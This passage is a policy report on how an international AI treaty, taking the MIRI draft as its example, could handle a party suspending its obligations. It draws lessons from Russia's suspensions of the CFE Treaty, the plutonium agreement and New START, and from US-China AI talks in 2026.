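# Suspension Clauses and Partial-Compliance Rules for an International AI Agreement

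## What treaty suspension is, and the kind of AI agreement it would apply to

Suspending a treaty means temporarily halting performance of some or all of its obligations while the treaty stays in force. The suspending state remains a party, so it must still meet any obligations it has not suspended, and it can resume the rest without signing or ratifying anything. Governments have suspended alliance commitments, dam-building projects and arms control agreements. Russia has suspended three arms control agreements and has not returned to full performance of any of them.

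Most treaties have rules for withdrawing but none for suspending obligations while remaining a party. So when a government announces a suspension, the other parties have to work out from general international law whether it had the right to suspend, which duties it still owes, how long the suspension may last and what it must do to end it, usually during the dispute that caused the suspension.

No international agreement limiting advanced AI exists, so nobody has yet had to answer these questions for one, but there are drafts. The running example here is the model treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with commentary on each. This report calls it the MIRI draft because it was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants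 governments to stop the race to build AI far more capable than people.

### Suspension and its neighbours

The 1951 ANZUS defence treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States provides a clear example of suspension. In the mid-1980s New Zealand closed its ports to nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships, and in 1986 the United States responded by suspending its security obligations to New Zealand under the treaty. New Zealand remained a party, and the treaty continued to operate between the United States and Australia. Military cooperation between New Zealand and the United States gradually resumed over the following decades without a formal end to the suspension.

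Breach means failing to perform a treaty obligation without a legal excuse, and a state in breach often denies it. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences did not allow one. It said for years that the radar was for tracking satellites, and admitted the violation only in 1989. A state that suspends a treaty instead announces what it is about to stop doing, but a suspension without a legal ground is still a breach. In 1989 Hungary suspended work on a system of Danube dams required by a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary had had no right to do so, and that the treaty was still in force.

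A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a wronged state may take, within limits, to induce the wrongdoer to comply. The treaty keeps operating, and the law excuses the wronged state for breaking it. In 1978 France refused to let Pan Am switch passengers to a smaller plane in London on the way to Paris. In response, the United States moved to bar some Air France flights to Los Angeles, and an arbitral tribunal accepted that it could. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, set out the limits in 2001. The response must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must stop once the wrongdoer complies. It may also breach an obligation under a different treaty.

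A government that shuts out foreign inspectors could defend the act as either a suspension or a countermeasure. Any breach by the other side can justify a countermeasure, but suspending a treaty in response to a breach requires a serious one. Governments will probably pick whichever label suits them.

Withdrawal is permanent exit, usually after a notice period. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, in 2019. As Scher and colleagues note, it cited Russian non-compliance, and Russia announced in 2025 that it too would no longer abide by the treaty. Expiry ends a treaty when its term runs out, without any party acting. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic arsenals, expired in December 2009 after its fifteen-year term.

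### The default rules in the Vienna Convention

When a treaty has no suspension rules of its own, the law comes from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (VCLT). Article 57 contains the two uncontroversial grounds for suspension. Parties may suspend a treaty if its terms allow it, or at any time if all of them consent.

Article 60 of the VCLT covers suspension without the other side's consent in response to a material breach. That means either a repudiation of the treaty that the VCLT does not permit, or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one gives the other a ground for suspending the treaty in whole or in part, or for ending it. In a treaty with more than two parties, the other parties can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. A party especially affected by the breach can suspend the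 treaty between itself and the offender. If a material breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others, any of them can suspend the treaty for itself toward every other party.

Arms control lawyers usually put disarmament treaties in that last group, because each party disarms on the condition that the rest do. An AI agreement of the MIRI kind would very likely belong there too. A serious violation by one state could then give every other party a lawful ground to stop performing its obligations towards everyone, including parties that had done nothing wrong.

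Two further grounds do not depend on fault. Article 61 lets a party suspend a treaty when something indispensable to carrying it out temporarily disappears (the usual examples are a river that dries up or a dam that collapses). Article 62 lets a party suspend after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A party cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. Hungary also argued a fundamental change of circumstances in the Danube case and lost.

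Rapid progress in AI probably would not let a party leave an AI agreement under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which applies only to changes the parties did not foresee. Scher and colleagues expect training methods to improve, and their draft agreement lets a technical body lower the limits when that happens. Parties that sign such a text could hardly claim later that they had not foreseen this progress.

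Article 65 requires a state that wants to suspend on one of these grounds to notify the other parties in writing, give its reasons, and allow at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. If a party objects, the parties must seek a solution by peaceful means. If they find none within twelve months, Article 66 allows any party to start a conciliation procedure through the United Nations, which ends in a non-binding report.

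Under Article 72, suspension releases the parties concerned from performing towards each other while it lasts, but otherwise leaves their legal relations under the treaty intact. During the suspension, they must refrain from acts that tend to obstruct a return to full performance.

These rules leave a great deal open, especially how long a suspension can last. The VCLT sets no maximum length, requires no periodic review, and does not oblige the suspending state to say what would end the suspension. It also gives little guidance on scope. Under Article 44, a state must by default suspend the whole treaty or none of it, with exceptions for clauses that can stand apart. Article 60 allows suspension "in part" after a material breach but does not specify which part. Nor does the VCLT list the acts that would breach the duty not to obstruct resumption. It is unclear, for example, whether a state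 obstructs resumption if it trains a powerful AI model during a suspension and keeps it, since the state could return to reporting and inspections the next day but would still have the model.

The United States signed the VCLT in 1970 but never ratified it, though the State Department regards many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined. China acceded in 1997 with a reservation to Article 66, so neither of the two states that matter most for AI has accepted that article's conciliation procedure. The VCLT's other rules would apply between them only as custom. The International Court of Justice has treated Articles 60 to 62 as largely a statement of custom, but a state outside the VCLT could much more easily dispute how firmly it is bound by details such as the three-month period.

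### What the MIRI draft would require

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would limit AI development by controlling computing capacity, or compute, because chips are easier to find and count than ideas. It measures a training run, the process that produces or alters a model, by the number of arithmetic operations it uses (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Article IV bans every run above 10^24 FLOP, and any run above 10^23 FLOP that further trains an existing model. The 10^24 limit is low by present standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

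A party planning a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first report it, along with all its code and training data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Inspectors from either country may refuse. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

Article V covers the chips and measures them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations a second. Any linked set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost around $500,000 in 2025) must be in a facility that the party has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. Each party must submit a register of the type, number and location of these chips within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, and update it at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving AI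 chips, at home or abroad.

Article VII provides for continuous monitoring of declared sites through inspectors, cameras, power measurements and similar means. Article X adds challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another party's request. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and no party has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, oversees this system. It acts by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

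Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses that need further study, and they say the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The draft is still a useful test case for suspension because its duties are specific.

The VCLT defaults fit such an agreement worst on timing. In the draft's commentary, 16 H100s take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. On the same assumptions, and ignoring the losses from linking so many chips, a data centre with 100,000 of them would take under three hours. Scher and colleagues consider sites of that size easy to find, so inspectors would know where it was. But a weekend's suspension would be long enough to reach 10^24 FLOP, and the VCLT's three-month notice period helps only if the suspending state is willing to wait.

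### What the draft leaves out

None of the fifteen articles contains a rule on suspension. A reader would look for one in the articles on disputes, protective actions and withdrawal.

Under Article XI, on disputes, a party that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, the Executive Council can take up the matter, and if it finds a violation it can demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective actions. But the council decides by consensus and begins with two members, the United States and China. The consensus rule covers all "proactive" decisions and does not define the word. Unless a finding of violation falls outside that rule, the council could not make one against either country without the accused state's own vote. The same applies to challenge inspections.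 In a dispute between the two founders, which is the dispute most worth planning for, Article XI would do little more than require the accused state to respond to the complaint.

Article XII, on protective actions, authorises any party, as a last resort, to use cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes against a state on credible evidence that the state is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Under Scher and colleagues' definitions, unauthorised development beyond the Article IV limits is presumed to have that aim, so a party that suspended the training ceiling and trained past it would be a potential target. A party that merely stopped updating its chip register would have violated Article V, but each of the other governments would decide alone whether the missing update was evidence of a superintelligence project. A suspension clause could settle that in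 advance. The closest the draft comes to addressing suspension is Article XII's bar on reprisals against a properly conducted protective action, which would presumably rule out suspending in response to one.

Article XV makes the agreement unlimited in duration and allows withdrawal on 12 months' notice, subject to heavy conditions. It does not address a party that stays in the agreement but stops meeting its obligations.

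Some provisions would have effects during a suspension even though they weren't designed for one. If China recalled its inspectors but kept every other promise, lawful training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would halt everywhere, including in states uninvolved in the dispute, because these runs need written approval from inspectors of both countries. Article VII also requires parties to switch off AI hardware when the technical body judges that it can no longer verify how they use it, but the suspending state could avoid this by vetoing the judgment.

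### Other AI texts

Like MIRI's treaty, the one proposed in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) has no suspension clause. It is shorter but sets the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and it provides for regulation of systems above 10^21 FLOP and self-reporting of large concentrations of hardware. Parties to a dispute consult and seek a settlement by peaceful means of their choice. A party may withdraw on six months' notice if it states the extraordinary events that led it to do so.

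The third text, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (Council of Europe, 2024), is real law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened it for signature in September 2024. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and any party can withdraw at any time, with effect a little over three months later. The final clauses, where a suspension rule would normally appear, do not include one. The Conference of the Parties can restrict the participation of a state that has lost its Council of Europe membership over serious violations of the organisation's principles, but this limits only the state's part in meetings, and its duties under the convention continue.

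The gap does less harm there. The convention does not limit training or provide for data centre inspections. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A government with a security grievance would rarely need to suspend any of it, because the activities it cared about would already be exempt. An agreement that capped compute could not work with exemptions that broad.

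### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Nothing the United States and China are now negotiating resembles the MIRI draft. In late September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The next round is planned for November, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for the technology, in a text quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), while the Chinese government's text uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

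Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The outcome was more limited. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI systems make, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement after the talks included this. Neither report makes clear whether officials also held the November round of the dialogue. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan on "strategic stability", according to Global Times' *China, US hold military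 maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

So there is a dialogue and a promised channel, but no agreed limits on training, chips or anything else that a party could suspend. The channel is still vague. An investor AFP consulted for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* wondered whether the text defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

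The United States openly objects to slowing down AI. VOA reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also said "we have to be careful". In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Beijing's objection is different. In Shenzhen, Xi called for joint work against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, a position that neither requires nor rules out a ceiling on training. That week, China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed rules that the US Commerce Department had issued unilaterally on 16 November to restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China is being asked to discuss AI risk with a government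 that is also cutting off its access to compute, and Chinese officials are unlikely to treat the two issues separately.

China and the United States held the first session of their AI dialogue in September as part of their eighth round of trade consultations, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A quarrel over tariffs or chips could therefore interrupt the AI talks before there is any treaty to suspend.

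## What Russia's three suspensions show a treaty drafter

Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty) in 2007, the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement in 2016, and New START, its last nuclear arms control treaty with the United States, in 2023. It later withdrew from the first two, and New START expired while Russia's suspension was still in effect.

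For each suspension, the useful details for a drafter are what ground Russia claimed, what it stopped doing, what it kept doing, which grievances from outside the treaty it added, and what it demanded before it would return. Each time, Russia also had a complaint about the treaty itself, and some of these complaints were fair.

### The conventional forces treaty, 2007 to 2023

The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the CFE Treaty in 1990. It capped the tanks, armoured combat vehicles, heavy artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that each side could keep in Europe, and required the parties to exchange data on them and accept inspections. By the end of 1991 the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had both dissolved.

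On 13 July 2007 President Vladimir Putin signed a decree suspending the treaty for Russia, to take effect 150 days after the other parties received notice. The treaty has no suspension clause, and Russia seems to have taken the 150 days from the notice period for withdrawal. Russia's parliament approved the suspension in November, and it began at midnight Moscow time on 12 December.

Russia's ground for suspension was "exceptional circumstances" related to the treaty's content. *Letter dated 18 July 2007* (Loshchinin, 2007), sent to the Conference on Disarmament by Russia's ambassador there, gives the Foreign Ministry's reasoning. The treaty assumed two opposed alliances, and one of them no longer existed. Former Soviet allies had joined NATO, so NATO's members together now held more arms than the treaty allowed their side. Some new members had never joined the treaty. The treaty's "flank"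 limits also restricted Russia's weapons in certain parts of its own territory, which the ministry said hindered the fight against terrorism.

An updated treaty signed in 1999 would have fixed some of this, but it never entered into force. NATO governments would not ratify it until Russia kept its promises about Georgia and Moldova, where it still had troops. Russia's delegation to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) called these demands "far-fetched" and unrelated to the treaty in a statement attached to the record of the OSCE's *533rd Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2007). NATO (2007) regarded them as commitments from the final act that accompanied the updated treaty. Moscow was right that they were not conditions of the 1990 treaty, the one it was suspending, but it had made the promises at the same conference that produced the updated treaty.

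The suspension covered the whole treaty. Russia stopped providing information and stopped hosting and conducting inspections, and it said it was no longer bound by any numerical limits. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia kept taking part in the treaty's governing body. Russia also said it had no plans, "in the current situation", for a massive build-up or for concentrating forces on its neighbours' borders, and that its future numbers would depend partly on the restraint of others.

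Neither of these Russian statements mentions one likely grievance, the US plan to put a missile defence radar in the Czech Republic and interceptors in Poland. The Acronym Institute's *NATO and Nuclear Weapons* (2007) attributed Putin's July announcement to anger at that plan. If that is right, a rule against unrelated grievances would not have caught this one, because Russia had enough complaints about the treaty itself that it could leave the plan unmentioned.

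Russia made five demands. It wanted compensation for NATO's enlargement, agreed restraint in stationing forces abroad, and an end to the flank limits on Russian territory. It also wanted Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Slovenia to join the treaty, and the updated version to enter into force and then be modernised further. These demands all concerned military forces in Europe, so they were much closer to the treaty's subject than Russia's later demands over plutonium. They were still very hard to meet, because all 30 parties had to ratify the updated treaty and four governments outside the treaty had to join. In the meantime Russia faced neither limits nor inspections, so it had little reason to settle for less.

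NATO's members objected that the treaty did not provide for the suspension, and McCormack (2007) made the same objection on behalf of the US State Department in *Statement Regarding Russian "Suspension" of the CFE Treaty*. But they chose not to respond in kind, and sent Russia their annual military data that same week. They maintained this policy for almost four years. In November 2011 the United States and its allies stopped sharing data with Russia and accepting its inspections, but continued both with the other parties. Russia left the governing body in March 2015. Putin signed a law denouncing the treaty on 29 May 2023, and the withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023, nearly sixteen years after the suspension began. The NATO members that were parties then suspended the treaty themselves.

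### The plutonium agreement, 2016 to 2025

The United States was more clearly at fault over plutonium. In 2000, the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus weapons-grade plutonium, and a 2010 protocol committed both to using it as reactor fuel. The American plant meant to make the fuel ran into unexpected costs, and the Obama administration proposed to dilute the plutonium and bury it in New Mexico instead. Experts convened by the US Energy Secretary in 2015 thought burial would satisfy the agreement but warned that Russia would have to accept it, according to *Russia Suspends Bilateral Agreement with United States Disposal of Weapons-Grade Plutonium* (2017), a case report published by the American Society of International Law. Russia refused, arguing that the United States could later recover the buried plutonium.

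In April 2016 Putin said publicly that the United States was violating the plutonium agreement. Arbatov (2016), a Russian arms control specialist, wrote in *The Ominous End of the Russia-U.S. Plutonium Agreement* that "strictly speaking, he had a point." Arbatov saw no American plan to put the buried plutonium back into warheads, since both countries had plenty to spare, but he thought Washington had put cost and convenience ahead of its commitment. It is arguable whether the United States had yet breached the agreement. The Russian government later described the fault as an intention to change the disposal method without Russian consent.

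Putin's decree of 3 October 2016 justified the suspension by citing a "radical change of circumstances", a threat to strategic stability from unfriendly American actions, and the inability of the United States to dispose of its own plutonium (translation in *Decree by the President of the Russian Federation*, 2016, from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts). The Kremlin also called the suspension a reciprocal measure and said that it did not violate the Vienna Convention. Russia therefore relied on both changed circumstances and American fault without having to choose between them.

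Russia's suspension of the plutonium disposition agreement was to take effect 120 days after the United States received notice. IPFM's *Russia suspends implementation of plutonium disposition agreement* (2016) found no termination or withdrawal mechanism in the agreement, and the decree suspending it relied on Russia's own law on treaties. IPFM expected Russia to keep disposing of plutonium but to feel free to drop the transparency and accountability measures. In the decree, Russia also promised not to use the plutonium for weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose.

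The decree contained no conditions for resumption. They came in a separate law, which Putin sent to parliament the same day. The lower house passed it on 19 October and the upper house approved it on 26 October, and it came into force on 31 October, according to TASS's *Putin signs federal law suspending plutonium disposal deal with US* (2016). TASS's *Russia may restart plutonium deal if US cancels Magnitsky Act* (2016) quotes the draft law at length, and the last item below comes from a government note quoted in Interfax's *Putin signs law on Russia's withdrawal from plutonium disposition agreement with U.S.* (2025). The United States would have to:

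- cut its military infrastructure and troop numbers in the countries that joined NATO after 1 September 2000 to their level on the day the agreement entered into force;
- repeal the 2012 Magnitsky Act, which penalises Russians suspected of human rights abuses, and the anti-Russian parts of a 2014 law supporting Ukraine;
- lift all its sanctions on Russian regions, companies and individuals;
- compensate Russia for the damage from those sanctions, including losses from Russia's own counter-sanctions;
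- present a clear plan for disposing of its plutonium irreversibly.

Only the last of these demands is about plutonium. Arbatov thought the Kremlin could not be naive enough to expect Washington to agree, and that it meant the list as a show of strength. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said at the time that the suspension might last indefinitely.

Russia's suspension of the plutonium agreement with the United States lasted nine years. The lower house voted to denounce the agreement on 8 October 2025, the upper house approved the denunciation on 22 October, and Putin signed the law on 27 October, according to IPFM's *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025). The government's explanatory note said that the United States had met none of Russia's conditions for resumption, and invoked Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on changed circumstances.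 Ryabkov told the lower house that nobody could now meet the conditions, according to TASS's *Russia's obligations under plutonium agreement with US no longer acceptable*. Russia had set those conditions on its own and then used the failure to meet them as part of its case for leaving.

It is unclear whether Russia's promise not to use the plutonium for weapons still applies. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) argues that it probably does, because the promise was in the 2016 decree and the denunciation law did not revoke it. But the explanatory note called it unreasonable to keep any further obligations regarding this plutonium. A later decree could cancel the promise in any case, and the United States has no treaty left under which to object.

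Sources disagree on whether the agreement ever entered into force. The State Department announced that it did so on 13 July 2011, and Interfax gives the same date. IPFM says it never did, because Russia did not officially publish its ratification law. If IPFM is right, the troop levels in the first condition are undefined, because they refer to the date of entry into force.

### New START, from a shared pause to suspension

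New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. Each side could carry out 18 on-site inspections a year. The two sides also exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. By February 2023 they had completed 328 inspections and sent 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), another American Society of International Law report.

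In March 2020 the two governments agreed to pause the inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They discussed a restart from mid-2021 but could not agree on one, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START*. In June 2022 the United States declined to renew the pause, and on 8 August it notified Russia that it intended to inspect a site.

Russia answered by temporarily exempting all its inspectable facilities from inspection, under a clause in the treaty's protocol. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) gave practical reasons, saying that Western sanctions had stopped normal flights between Russia and the United States, American allies had closed their airspace to planes carrying Russian inspectors, and transit countries had tightened their visa rules. It said American inspectors faced none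 of these obstacles. The ministry also cited the pandemic, and promised to cancel the exemptions as soon as the two sides resolved these problems.

Russia's complaint about access had some basis, because Western governments had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft. The U.S. State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) replied that the inspectors had visas and usable air routes and could also take commercial flights. No neutral body examined which account was right.

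The two governments also read the exemption clause differently. Russia described it as allowing exemptions "in exceptional cases, and for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty". The United States argued that the clause covered particular problems at particular sites, and that Russia had not named any. The words Russia relied on do not limit the number of sites or the length of an exemption. A similar clause in an AI agreement would let a party close all its data centres to inspectors at once while claiming to comply.

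The treaty had a forum for such disputes, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was due to meet in November 2022. Russia called off the session shortly before it was to start, citing poor relations with Washington, and would not set a new date. The State Department said that every topic Russia had raised was on the agenda, and that the treaty required the session to take place within 45 days of its proposed start. In January 2023 the department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty's requirements on both inspections and meetings.

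Moscow's position then hardened. On 8 February, in its *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023), the Russian Foreign Ministry denied any violation and still professed commitment to the treaty. But it ruled out any concession, including sessions of the commission, until Washington reviewed its "hostile policy" towards Russia. Six months earlier Russia had asked for changes to flights and visas, but now it made even a meeting about them depend on American policy in general.

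### The suspension of February 2023

Putin announced the suspension of New START on 21 February 2023 and signed the law on it a week later. He stressed that Russia was not withdrawing. The treaty had no provision for suspension (Bugos 2023, *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension*). Under the new law, only Russia's president can decide to return to the treaty.

The Russian Foreign Ministry claimed two legal grounds that day, material breach and a fundamental change of circumstances. Its claim of breach concerned the core of the treaty. It said that the United States had removed more than 100 weapons from the treaty's count by renaming them or declaring them converted to non-nuclear use, without letting Russia reliably check the conversions. The State Department called this false, saying that it had shown Russia the converted submarine launchers and B-52H bombers as the treaty required,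 and that Russia could inspect them. It added that the two sides had already worked out voluntary extra measures on the launchers, so American officials had evidently thought the concern worth negotiating about.

For the second ground, the ministry relied on the treaty's preamble, which refers to mutual trust and indivisible security. It argued that Washington now sought Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine and that Russia would not have signed under those conditions. It also objected to American missile defences, which Russia had warned about when it signed. It noted that Ukraine had attacked some of the bases open to inspection, and alleged that the United States had helped. A government at war has an understandable reason to keep its enemy's main supplier out of such bases. Washington replied that the treaty already gave each side the means to protect inspected sites, and that the war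 did not excuse Russia from its obligations.

Inspections, data exchanges, meetings and the treaty's routine notifications either ended or did not resume. Russia said it would observe the numerical limits until the treaty expired and would keep giving notice of long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

The United States also promised to keep sending launch notices, and in June 2023 it said it was still doing so. It did not publicly accuse Russia of stopping its own notices at the time, even though the State Department listed Russia's other failures in detail. This suggests that the exchange continued, but it does not prove that Russia sent every notice. A separate agreement between the two governments covered launch notices, so suspending New START did not affect them.

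Russia's promise to keep to the limits was harder to check. In its last declaration, dated 1 September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the ceiling. Satellites can count missile silos, but inspectors have to look at a missile to see how many warheads it carries. The Pentagon said several times in early 2023 that it saw no change in Russia's nuclear posture. The State Department had found no significant activity above the limits in 2022, but it warned that its confidence would fall the longer it went without inspections and notifications.

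Russia's terms for a return were vague. The ministry asked for political will and "general de-escalation". Ryabkov said that Russia would not end the suspension until the United States showed it was ready to abandon its hostile policy, chiefly over Ukraine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Neither Ryabkov nor the ministry said how anyone would judge whether these terms had been met. The ministry also urged Washington to do nothing that might hinder resumption, a request that resembles the duty the Vienna Convention puts on both sides during a suspension.

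### How Washington responded, and how the treaty ended

The United States did not suspend New START in return. It held that Russia's suspension was legally invalid, that Russia therefore still owed every obligation, and that the United States could take countermeasures to bring it back. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four:

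- From 30 March 2023 it withheld the twice-yearly data.
- From 1 June it withheld notifications about the location and status of its weapons.
- It revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and the clearances of their aircraft.
- It stopped offering telemetry, the flight data from missile tests, though it said the treaty didn't require it to send this without an agreement in the consultative commission.

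The United States called these steps proportionate and reversible. It gave Russia advance notice, kept to the numerical limits and still published its total numbers on 15 May.

The United States stopped sending Russia data about a month after Russia suspended New START, whereas NATO's members had kept sending it data under the CFE Treaty for almost four years. Neither approach brought Russia back. In March 2023 the State Department argued that Russian inspectors already held the visas they needed, and by June it was cancelling those visas. A government can defend that as pressure to comply, but by the summer almost nothing remained of New START's verification on either side.

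The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the parties had used in 2021, and the suspension did not postpone its expiry. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for at least a year after expiry. The Russian Foreign Ministry said in its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) that Washington never formally replied, and that neither party was now bound by any obligation under the treaty.

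### How far three cases from one state can be trusted

These cases cannot show that better clauses would have changed the outcome. All three suspensions came from one state under one president, during a long decline in its relations with the same group of governments. If that decline caused both the suspensions and the failure to return, Russia might have responded to a tighter text by withdrawing or simply breaking the rules. Neither the CFE Treaty nor New START had a suspension clause, and there is no similar treaty with one to compare them to. The closest provision, New START's exemption clause, gave Russia six months of legal cover.

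The choice of cases also matters. These are suspensions that ended badly, and others, such as the American one towards New Zealand, did not.

A treaty's wording probably still affects how a state suspends and what it has to explain, even if it doesn't decide whether the state comes back. In 2007 Russia gave 150 days' notice, in 2022 it looked for a clause to justify closing its sites, and in 2016 and 2023 it gave its reasons in the language of the Vienna Convention. It would not have done this if it cared nothing for legal cover.

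Parties to an AI agreement would also have less time to respond to a suspension. Nuclear arsenals change slowly, so the United States could accept an unverified promise about warheads for a while. An unverified promise about training runs would give much less assurance, because a large data centre could exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling on training within hours.

| Question | CFE Treaty (2007) | Plutonium agreement (2016) | New START (2023) | What a drafter has to settle |
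|---|---|---|---|---|
| What ground did Russia claim? | "Exceptional circumstances": an outdated treaty and an update that NATO would not ratify | Changed circumstances, a threat to strategic stability, and American failure to dispose of plutonium as agreed | Material breach and a fundamental change of circumstances | Who decides whether a ground is real, and may a party suspend before the decision? |
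| What stopped? | Data, inspections and all numerical limits | Cooperation under the agreement, including its transparency measures | Inspections, data exchange, routine notifications and meetings | May a party pause verification at all, and for how long? |
| What continued? | Attendance at the governing body, and a loose promise of restraint | A promise, in a Russian decree, of no military use | The numerical limits, by Russia's own promise, and launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Which duties continue as treaty obligations, and which belong in a separate agreement? |
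| Which outside grievances were attached? | Probably American missile defence plans, which the formal statements left out | Sanctions, the Magnitsky Act, support for Ukraine, and US forces in newer NATO states | The war in Ukraine and American policy towards Russia in general | May a party cite disputes outside the agreement, and what if it hides them? |
| What did Russia demand for a return? | Five changes to the rules on forces in Europe, some needing the consent of many states | Troop cuts, repeal of US laws, an end to sanctions, compensation and a disposal plan | "General de-escalation", as judged by Russia's president | Must the terms be specific, within the other side's power and fixed from the start, and does the treaty's clock keep running? |

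## Should the agreement define lawful suspension?

An AI agreement could forbid suspension, let a party suspend on stated conditions, or leave the subject out, as the MIRI draft does.

Arms control negotiators usually leave out a definition of lawful suspension. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, found no provision for temporary non-performance in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty or most of the SALT agreements on strategic weapons, although some of these let a party withdraw on notice. Leaving out the definition spares negotiators a hard argument. It also makes every suspension legally doubtful from the start, which may make governments hesitate to suspend. When Russia suspended New START, the United States could call the suspension invalid without having to show that Russia had not met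 the terms of a clause.

The drawback is that the Vienna Convention's defaults then apply, and they set no time limit. In *Treaties in Limbo*, a student post for the Fordham International Law Journal, Caroline Zisette argues that New START had this problem, since it stayed formally in force for years after its inspections and data exchanges stopped. She wants future arms control agreements to have clearer rules on how long a suspension may last and which obligations a party may pause. She does not think this requires rewriting the law of treaties, so a single agreement could set its own rules.

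An outright ban has precedents too. The 1984 Convention against Torture accepts no exceptional circumstances, including war, as a justification for torture. That ban works because a government gains nothing by torturing people in response to another government's torture. The duties in an AI agreement, however, would be reciprocal. If China discovered secret American training runs and suspension were banned, its only options would be to keep complying, give 12 months' notice of withdrawal, or break the agreement. Few governments would sign on those terms. A ban on suspending particular duties is much more plausible.

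Britain argued in 1947 that an express suspension clause was needed to restrain governments, not to give them a freedom they would otherwise lack. States were then negotiating what became the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In Britain's view, general international law did not strictly bind states to their conventions in wartime unless those conventions provided otherwise.

### The parts of a clause, and three that exist

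A suspension clause has to settle five things:

- the grounds on which a party may suspend;
- the notice and reasons it must give;
- who judges whether the grounds are real;
- the scope, meaning which obligations it may suspend;
- the maximum length.

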